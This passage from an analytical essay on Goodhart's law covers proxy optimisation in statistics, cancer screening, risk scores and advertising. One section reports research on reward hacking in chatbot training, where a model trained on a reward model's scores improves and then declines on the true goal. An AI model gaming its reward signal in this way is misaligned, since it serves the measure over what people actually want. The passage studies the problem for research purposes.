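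Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal, and that the goal and the score's errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest scorer of 10 candidates will then be, on average, 0.77 standard deviations above the mean on the goal. The highest scorer of 1,000 will be 1.62 above it. Under these assumptions, a wider search never lowers the expected gain, however noisy the score is.

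Suppose corruption replaces one score in a thousand with a random number far above any uncorrupted score. Whenever the pool contains at least one corrupt score, the top-scoring candidate is, on average, no better than one chosen at random.

| Candidates searched | Gain with normal errors | Gain with one corrupt score in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
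| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

A recruiter who reads a hundred applications can almost ignore the corruption. When software reads ten thousand, the top-scoring applicant is no better than one chosen at random, even though the score, the candidates and the rate of corruption haven't changed. A pilot with a hundred applications would have made the score look excellent.

This is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, so that a single extreme value can outweigh all the others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two general results about selecting everything above a rising cut-off. If the errors are independent of the goal and have sufficiently light tails, the average goal value among the selected grows without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.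 If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average returns to what it would have been with no selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes as selection on a proxy score becomes stricter. When the score's errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection improves the goal and then makes no further difference. When the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the goal rises, falls sharply and returns to the unselected average. In their illustration, this happens even though the errors vary only 1/256 as much as the goal, which gives the score and the goal a correlation above 0.9999 before selection. They derive a rough warning that, with such errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

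Heavy tails in the goal have the opposite effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal follows a power law with a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation between score and goal approaches 1 among the very highest scorers. A drug search could fit this description if a few compounds are hundreds of times more useful than the rest and the assay's errors are modest. An extreme result would then usually be a real discovery, and testing more compounds would be well worthwhile.

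Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal can wipe out a gain, but they don't push the goal below the average of an unselected group. Errors can do that only if they are larger where the goal is worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where low values of the goal tend to come with large upward errors, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises. Job applicants might behave like this if the least able had the most to gain from exaggerating. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, where the goal falls without limit. The error in their case averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, so the usual summary statistics for a measure would not reveal the problem.

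Even when the tails are light, selection can fail if the error in a candidate's score depends on the candidate's true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for middling ones. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large positive error.

A proxy's error can also depend on how people react to the option chosen. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a designer chooses among 100,000 recommendation algorithms by predicting how satisfied a user will be with each. The prediction underestimates how much the recommendations will change the user's tastes. Predicted and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across all the algorithms, but the algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of only 986. Another algorithm in the pool would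 have achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive, since they chose its assumptions to illustrate a feedback loop.

### Rise and fall in reward models

The best experimental evidence of a turning point comes from training chatbots. A company can't ask people to rate every answer, so it trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. It then uses the reward model as a proxy for what people want, training the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly.

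*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a classic 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A large fixed model stood in for human judges, and its scores counted as the true reward. Smaller reward models, trained on its choices, served as the proxy. The experimenters could therefore track the true reward as well as the proxy while they increased the optimisation pressure. The true reward rose roughly with the square root of the chatbot's distance from its original behaviour, and then declined. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. When a chatbot writes *N* answers and submits the one with the highest score, the distance is at most about ln *N* − 1 for large *N*.

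The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also cites a proof that, for a broad class of selection methods, performance on the goal inevitably rises and then falls. The proof can't cover every case, since normally distributed errors that are independent of the goal never produce a decline.

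The cause of the decline in reward models is unclear. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts and searching for texts with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. By their theorem, light tails and independent errors together should have prevented a decline, so they suspect that the errors are not independent. The texts that a reward model overrates most may also be texts that people particularly dislike. They also say that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that the models in the 2023 experiment might have had them.

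In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tracked this decline in a creative writing task. One AI model wrote pairs of stories, a second judged which was better, and the first was trained on those judgments. A larger reference judge, trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, rated the first model's progress on the Elo scale from chess, which expresses how often one competitor would beat another.

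In one run, the writer's rating climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the reference judge would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. This writer was trained with a judge that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. With such judges, the two smallest writers peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, a medium-sized one at about step 320, and the largest at about step 130. The largest writer also reached the highest peak, so greater capability brought more improvement at first but an earlier decline.

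The decline was not universal. Most writers did better with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. Writers with these judges lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for writers with reasoning judges. When Raychev and colleagues allowed stronger optimisation by loosening the constraint that keeps a writer close to its original behaviour, the reference rating improved across almost the whole range they tried, from a peak of 357 under the tightest setting to 1,122 under the loosest.

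A more accurate judge wasn't always a better target either. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced writers with lower peaks. In another test, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than the fully trained version with 82.3%. As with Baker's point about correlation, a measure's accuracy on existing cases is a poor guide to what happens when somebody optimises for it.

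The reference judge is itself a proxy for what readers enjoy. In one group of highly rated stories, 94% began with the same line. If readers value variety, it is an omitted feature here, and training nearly eliminated it from the openings while the rating rose. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the supposedly better writers' work in 42, about what chance would produce. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimising one measure can reverse progress on another, but weaker evidence about the quality of the stories.

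These are also mostly declines from a peak. They show that continued optimisation can undo part of an earlier gain, and they support the concern that an efficiency gain can do harm. The strong version of Goodhart's law requires a much larger fall, one that leaves performance on the goal worse than before training began.

### Can anyone tell where the turning point is?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation starts to undo earlier gains. Developers would need to know how the errors in their measure behave at extreme scores, and for that they would need a precise statement of the goal. If they had one, they wouldn't be using a proxy. The paper, which is about general-purpose AI systems, treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for them and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. A ministry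 has the same problem when it cannot observe what pupils will remember in twenty years.

One reply is that the theorems concern only the long run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes where the optimiser ends up, and the results on error tails describe what happens as the cut-off becomes ever stricter. None of them shows how quickly an ordinary institution would get there. Neth accepts this and grants that proxy optimisation may improve things in the short run. He also notes that events outside the optimiser's control may keep it from ever driving the omitted features to their minimum, though he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

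The reply is right about what the theorems establish. Not knowing where the turning point is is no reason to think it is close, and a limit set without that knowledge can forgo large gains. In the worked example, an optimiser that starts from (2, 2) and stops at 3 units of happiness gets only half the available gain.

The turning point is also less mysterious in some settings than the argument implies. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on how much optimisation can achieve with a limited amount of information about the goal. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

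σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the distance the chatbot may move from its original behaviour, *M* is the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. Once *K* exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. They therefore advise letting *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*. For a chatbot that picks the best of *N* answers, the number worth trying then grows roughly in proportion to *M*.

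They tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*) and up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest true reward achievable with each reward model closely followed the square root of ln *M*, and the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in each setting. That square root increases by only 40% when *M* grows 500-fold, so better information about the goal raises the peak slowly.

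Aouad and colleagues could find each peak by checking the true reward at many levels of optimisation because their true reward was another computer model, available at any time. Their formula also treats the comparisons as information about the goal itself, even if noisy. A school system that has never measured what children get from music has no such data, and more test results would not provide them.

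Institutions can check some of the relevant facts beforehand. Kwa and colleagues inferred from the distribution of scores that errors were probably light-tailed, and any owner of a measure can inspect that distribution. An employer, for example, could check whether a few applications score far outside the normal range. This would not show whether the score's errors are largest for the weakest applicants, or whether the score omits something important. To find out, someone has to observe the goal directly in at least some of the highest-scoring cases.

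The long-run defence is also weaker for AI than for slower methods, because faster optimisation shortens the long run. Raychev and colleagues' largest writer reached its peak in less than a third of the training steps that the smallest ones needed. In the example with corrupt scores, searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 brought a remote theoretical limit within routine reach. Neth suggests that institutions stop when they notice the goal declining, but concedes that the effects may be delayed and hard to attribute. Suppose a ministry surveys adult literacy every five years. If schools need twenty years to adapt fully to a new test, the ministry has several chances to notice a decline. If AI lets schools adapt in two years, literacy can rise and fall between one survey and the next.

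## Health screening and risk scores: does the measure hold for the extra cases AI finds?

Cancer screening programmes, like the ministry with its five-yearly literacy survey, wait years to find out whether they are working. They aim to prevent deaths from cancer, but a change in the death rate can take ten years or more to appear, so managers track how many cancers, or growths that might become cancers, doctors find. AI raises these detection rates in breast and bowel screening. Whether patients benefit depends on the extra cases, which doctors would have missed without the software.

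### The value of one more case

A proxy's validity at the margin (Δ*G*/Δ*P*, for a goal *G* and a proxy *P*) can be very different from the average, *G*/*P*.

Suppose a breast screening programme finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and treating them early prevents one death. On average, each detected cancer accounts for a fifth of a prevented death. New software then finds a sixth cancer. We can't assume that this one also accounts for a fifth, because it is a cancer that radiologists used to miss. It may be a dangerous tumour at a curable stage, in which case finding it does more good than average. It may also be growing too slowly to ever trouble the woman, in which case finding it is overdiagnosis and exposes her to surgery and worry without any benefit. If most of the extra cases are overdiagnosed, validity at the margin is negative, even though screening as a whole still saves lives.

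### Breast screening

Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial measured both the detection rate and an outcome closer to the goal. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

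*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three main reports. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44% less reading to do. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come from sending many more healthy women for further tests.

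*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Finding harmless tumours can raise a programme's detection rate, but it won't reduce interval cancers, because such tumours would rarely have come to light between rounds. The interval rate also reflects cancers that one radiologist missed and a second might have caught.

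There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI made the rate worse by more than a set margin of 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the researchers could narrowly rule out a 20% increase but could not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

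Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the number of detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because detecting overdiagnosed cancers also raises sensitivity. If all of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women had been overdiagnosed, and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%, a rise about two thirds as large as the actual one.

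The number of interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000 women, while detections rose by 1.4. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, after the two years of follow-up, or never. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The fact that they were invasive supports this argument, because overdiagnosis is a greater worry with tumours that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and AI did not improve sensitivity for those. But a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused harm could also be small and confined to the breast. None of the three reports covers overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

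With AI, radiologists did little more than half of the usual reading, and interval cancers became at most slightly more common. A programme short of radiologists would benefit from that even if the extra detections were worth very little, provided that treating them did not do much harm.

Sánchez also describes two experiments that give reason to worry about relying on software. In one, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong answer. In the other, ten readers' median sensitivity for cancers the software had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the software. Both experiments contained far more software errors than a clinic would normally see. In MASAI, many cancers that radiologists missed because they relied on the software would have turned up later as interval cancers, so the trial's main result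 already includes much of this harm.

Interval cancers are worth tracking separately because software changes after a trial ends, and an update can improve a model on the cancers radiologists already find without improving it on the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers the figure hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Some interval cancers are probably invisible at the time of screening, so no version could flag them all.

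### Bowel screening

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over many years, though many never do. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software analyses the video during the examination and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

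Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, mainly by finding more small adenomas. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, rose only from 0.12 to 0.13 per colonoscopy, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors found a broader category of advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with AI, compared with 11.5% without it, a difference that was probably not due to chance. They also found polyps that do not lead to cancer in more patients, 34.0% compared with 28.8%.

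The detection rate counts a three-millimetre adenoma the same as a three-centimetre one, so it leaves out how dangerous a growth is. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, point out that an endoscopist who has found one adenoma gains nothing on this measure by finding a second, and could stop looking as carefully. They suggest also counting adenomas per colonoscopy, which AI increases.

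Puig and Pellisé's editorial concerns people whose stool test had found blood, which made them more likely to have dangerous growths. In a trial with more than a thousand such people, AI helped doctors find more adenomas but did not change how often they found advanced ones. An earlier, larger trial had a similar result. Puig and Pellisé suspect a ceiling effect, in which doctors who already find most of the dangerous growths have little room to improve.

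Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2024), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, come closest to testing whether the measure holds for extra cases. They followed 485,615 patients of 789 Polish doctors for a median of ten years and compared the doctors whose adenoma detection rates improved with those whose rates did not. The table gives colorectal cancers per 100,000 patients per year after a colonoscopy.

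| Doctor's detection rate at the start | Rate improved | Rate did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | 31.8 | 40.7 |
| Above 26% | 23.4 | 22.5 |

Among doctors whose detection rates started below 26%, improvement was associated with about 9 fewer cancers. Among those who started above 26%, there was no sign of a benefit, though the confidence interval allows for a difference of several cancers in either direction. Over the whole range, patients of doctors with higher detection rates have fewer cancers, so the measure looks valid on average. Its validity at the margin seems high for the weaker doctors and low, perhaps zero, for the rest.

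In the AI trials, doctors without AI already had an average detection rate of 36.7%. This is a reason to expect less from AI than we would from the overall relationship between detection and cancer. However, we can't compare that figure directly with the Polish rates, because detection rates also depend on the patients' age and sex and on why they came.

The detection rate also has a causal problem of the kind that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. A doctor with a high rate may be careful in other ways, for example by removing polyps completely, and that care may prevent some of the cancers. Software that points out small adenomas raises the rate without making the doctor more careful in other ways. Pilonis and colleagues observed doctors who improved by any means, and could not tell how much of the benefit came from the additional adenomas.

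Only long-term trials can settle this. In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England. They included 43 studies of detection software and found no data on its effect on later cancers or deaths. Puig and Pellisé hope that ACCEPT, a large trial now under way, will supply some.

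### Three panels and three recommendations

In 2025 three expert panels had to advise doctors without such data. They relied on a simulation in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025), which projected outcomes for people in their sixties over the ten years after a screening colonoscopy. The table gives the results per 10,000 people, as Bretthauer and colleagues report them.

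| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People needing surveillance colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more | 582 to 688 more |

Doctors recommend surveillance colonoscopies, which are repeat examinations, to people who have had adenomas. On these figures, about 58 more people need surveillance for each cancer that AI prevents. At the favourable end of the confidence interval, where AI prevents 35 cancers, the number is 18. At the other end, there are more cancers as well as the extra surveillance.

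Hassan and colleagues projected the 11 prevented cancers by assuming a relationship between detection rates and cancer, based on observational studies that include the Polish one. The figure is therefore not independent evidence that the additional adenomas matter, and they report that their results are sensitive to that assumption. For people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, they projected a smaller benefit, 5 fewer cancers per 10,000, and a much smaller burden, with 82 more people needing surveillance.

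The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy. Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, explain that the AGA panel had very little confidence in the estimates for cancers and deaths, and also considered the extra surveillance and the cost. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the detection rate an important surrogate outcome. The panel accepted that AI improves this rate, but did not think the improvement was enough to justify a recommendation.

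*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), from a panel convened by the medical journal *BMJ*, makes a weak recommendation against routine use. The panel considered what an individual patient would want and left costs for a later edition. The benefits were small, if they existed at all, while many patients would probably face more colonoscopies. The panel expected most patients to decide that it wasn't worth it, but acknowledged that people would differ.

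By contrast, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of AI, restricted to screening and surveillance. Bretthauer and colleagues explain that the majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer and death than to the burden of extra examinations and overdiagnosis. The six dissenters thought the benefit too small to justify that burden.

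The panels largely agreed on the facts. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the American and *BMJ* panels collaborated on the evidence review, and that the European panel worked from the *BMJ* panel's tables. The American panel declined to make a recommendation because the evidence was so uncertain. The other two panels asked what a well-informed patient would choose. They had to guess, because the *BMJ* panel had found no relevant studies of what patients want from this software, and they guessed differently. More trials with the adenoma detection rate as their outcome would not resolve the disagreement, but a trial that counted cancers would help, as would asking patients how many extra colonoscopies they would accept to avoid one cancer.

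Part of the burden comes from the surveillance rules rather than the software. Doctors wrote those rules for adenomas found by eye, and the AGA suggests reassessing the recommended intervals as AI increases detection. If doctors removed a tiny adenoma without calling the patient back any earlier, the patient would keep whatever protection the removal gives and avoid much of the burden. Whether the detection rate is a valid measure for the extra cases AI finds therefore depends partly on what doctors do with those cases.

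### When the software is switched off

An AI system may also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after that change. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

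The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a seasonal pattern or another change at the same time could explain part of the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

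This kind of deskilling would matter when the equipment failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it, but it would not harm patients whose colonoscopies are always done with AI. It could also make AI look better than it is in trials where the same doctors work with and without the software, because some of the measured difference would come from a decline in their unassisted work.

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting effect of AI use on how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it was 31.9% before,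 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, because three of those with lower rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors' performance after AI was removed, while Budzyń and colleagues measured it on days without AI, when the doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors have to work without AI. Alternatively, their experienced doctors may never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their results. Their trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

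Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees and early-career doctors first. The Polish cancer data support the slightly different rule of giving it to doctors with low detection rates, whatever their experience. These groups differed in the Norwegian trial, where the inexperienced doctors found more polyps than the experienced ones even without AI.

### Choosing what a risk score predicts

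Hospitals and insurers also use software to decide who should get help, and they have to choose the outcome it learns to predict, which machine-learning researchers call its label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The score's label was the cost of a patient's care. Sánchez cites an industry estimate that such tools covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

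Cost is a convenient label because every health system records it, and sicker patients tend to cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill, because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

A score can predict its label perfectly and still misallocate care. Suppose need is measured in points, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and has the same distribution in two groups of patients. The health system spends $1,000 a year per point of need on patients in the first group and $700 on patients in the second, who make up 12% of the total. The software predicts everyone's costs exactly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $15,000. A patient in the first group then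 qualifies with just over 15 points of need, while a patient in the second must have more than 21.

In this example the correlation between cost and need across all patients is above 0.97, because most of the variation in cost reflects need and the group that the score treats badly is too small to lower the correlation much. The predictions already have no error, so better software can't help and the hospital has to change the label. A less accurate model might even do slightly less damage, if its mistakes happened to blur the difference between the groups.

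Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sánchez points out that they simulated this with the records of 49,618 patients at a single academic hospital and did not measure the effect of using a corrected score. The simulation still shows how much can depend on a choice that few doctors who saw the scores would have known about.

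A label based on illness also has weaknesses. If it counts recorded diagnoses, people who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are, and the records may partly reflect what hospitals can bill for. Test results are better evidence, but only for people who have had the tests. Even a perfect measure of illness would rank patients by how sick they are, not by how much the extra care would help them.

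Audits of risk scores often check only how well a score predicts its label, which can still reveal poor performance. Sánchez describes an independent test of a system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not noticed its poor performance because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The cost-based score would have done well on the same kind of test, since it predicted costs well. To find its fault, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare patients' scores with their health.

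## Marketing: predicted behaviour, caused behaviour and whose interest counts

A score that ranks patients by how sick they are does not rank them by how much extra care would help. Marketers face the same problem with customers, but they can study it more easily than hospitals can because withholding an advert from random customers harms nobody and the sales figures arrive within weeks.

Most AI systems in marketing predict what each person will do, such as buy something, cancel a subscription or click on a post. But a predicted purchase might have happened without the advert, and people often click on posts they would rather not have seen. Even if a company measures exactly what it wants, its goal may be bad for its customers.

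### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

An advert's incremental effect on a person is the difference between her chance of buying if she sees it and her chance of buying if she doesn't. Advertising platforms usually don't report this effect. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* explains that standard reports count purchases according to attribution rules, such as counting any purchase within seven days of a click on the advert. To measure incremental purchases, Google compares people who saw the adverts with a control group who didn't.

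Suppose a shop makes $30 on every sale and can advertise to 1,000 people at $1 each. It can choose regular customers or occasional ones. Its report counts every purchase by someone who saw the advert.

| | Regular customers | Occasional customers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the advert | 400 | 50 |
| Purchases with the advert | 410 | 100 |
| Additional purchases | 10 | 50 |
| Cost per reported purchase | $2.44 | $10 |
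| Cost per additional purchase | $100 | $20 |
| Profit from advertising | −$700 | +$500 |

The shop loses money by advertising to its regular customers because 400 of them would have bought anyway, even though the report makes them look like a target four times as good. If the shop tells its software to find the people most likely to buy, better prediction makes the loss worse. Perfect software would find 1,000 people who were already certain to buy. The shop would waste its whole $1,000, while the report would show a cost of only $1 per purchase.

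Likely buyers can still be the right target. Suppose that an advert raises everybody's odds of buying by 65%. Someone with a 2% chance of buying becomes 1.3 percentage points more likely to buy, and someone with a 10% chance becomes 5.5 points more likely. The effect peaks at about 12 points for people with a chance a little below 50%, then shrinks to 3.7 points at 90% and 0.8 points at 98%. For a product that few people are likely to buy, the likeliest buyers are therefore the most persuadable, and better prediction helps. The proxy stops working once the software is good enough to find people who have already decided to buy.

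The economist Maximilian Kasy gives a formula that helps to show when prediction is enough. In Kasy (2024), *The Political Economy of AI*, a bank or an employer chooses a rule *h*(*X*), which equals 1 if it should lend to or hire a person with characteristics *X* and 0 if it shouldn't. A typical objective is to maximise the average of

*h*(*X*) × (*Y* − *c*)

where *Y* is the outcome and *c* is a threshold or cost. A bank can apply this rule using predictions of *Y* alone, because people who get no loan have nothing to repay. An advertiser can't, because people who see no advert may still buy. It has to replace *Y* with *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, the outcome with the advert minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so ordinary sales records don't contain the quantity that the software should predict. Companies usually have to estimate it by experiment.

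### eBay's adverts and the customers who were leaving

Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis drew attention to this problem in 2015, when they published experiments run at eBay. The company had been paying search engines to show its adverts to people who typed in its name. When it stopped, almost all the lost clicks came back through the free search results on the same page. Blake and colleagues also switched off adverts for other searches in some parts of the United States. New and infrequent customers bought less without them. Frequent customers bought about as much as before, but most of the advertising money was spent on them, and the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had made the same advertising look highly profitable.

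Eva Ascarza found a similar problem in campaigns to keep customers. Companies commonly predict which customers are likely to leave (churn) and send them an offer. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* describes her alternative. The company first sends the offer to a random part of a pilot group. It then compares the people who received the offer with those who didn't, using a statistical model to estimate how the offer's effect varies with customers' characteristics and past behaviour. Among the remaining customers, it sends the offer to those whom the offer is predicted to influence most.

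Ascarza compared the approaches using data from two field experiments. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer, instead of their risk of leaving, reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk raised churn. The risk score then had negative validity at the margin, even if it correctly predicted who would leave.

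An offer can drive customers away by making them think about what they pay. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a company that encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of a control group. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports Ascarza's explanation that the message alerted some people to how much they were spending and led others to look at competitors. The increase in departures was largest among customers whose usage was falling or varied a lot and those who often exceeded their allowance, and much smaller among customers with steady, growing usage.

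Minimising churn may still not maximise profit, since some customers are worth more than others and offers cost money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by how much an offer would change their future payments, minus the offer's cost, and gives more weight to model errors that involve more money. In two field experiments, this method produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models. It can use much of the same data as a churn score, but the company has to choose a different outcome for the software to predict.

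### Do automated adverts cause more sales?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells an automated service called Advantage+ that chooses audiences, budgets and adverts. Haus, a company that measures the effects of advertising, analysed 640 experiments over 18 months. The experiments measured the sales that adverts caused by switching adverts off in some regions and comparing total sales there with sales elsewhere. Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) puts the average increase from Meta's adverts at about 19% of a brand's main measure, such as revenue from new customers.

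Automation did not clearly improve on this. AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)* reports that Advantage+ beat manually managed campaigns in 42% of tests. Its incremental return per dollar was 12% lower, even though advertisers spent 18% less per day on it. Lower spending should have raised the return, because the first dollars normally go to the best opportunities. Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested that the system may be so good at finding purchases that it reaches people who were going to buy anyway.

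That would fit the shop example, but Haus did not test the explanation directly. Standard reports can also understate the effect of adverts. Kory said that reports based on clicks did so by about 15% on average for Meta's adverts, presumably because some people see an advert and buy later without clicking.

Meta has since introduced a setting called Incremental Attribution, which makes the system look for purchases that an advert would cause. Haus' *Meta Is Changing Its Attribution Settings* reports that it beat the standard setting in only 43% of early tests. More recent results are better. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compares the incremental returns under the two settings as a ratio, with a value above 1 favouring the new setting.

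| Period | Average ratio | 80% interval | Brands selling only direct to consumers | Brands with other sales channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

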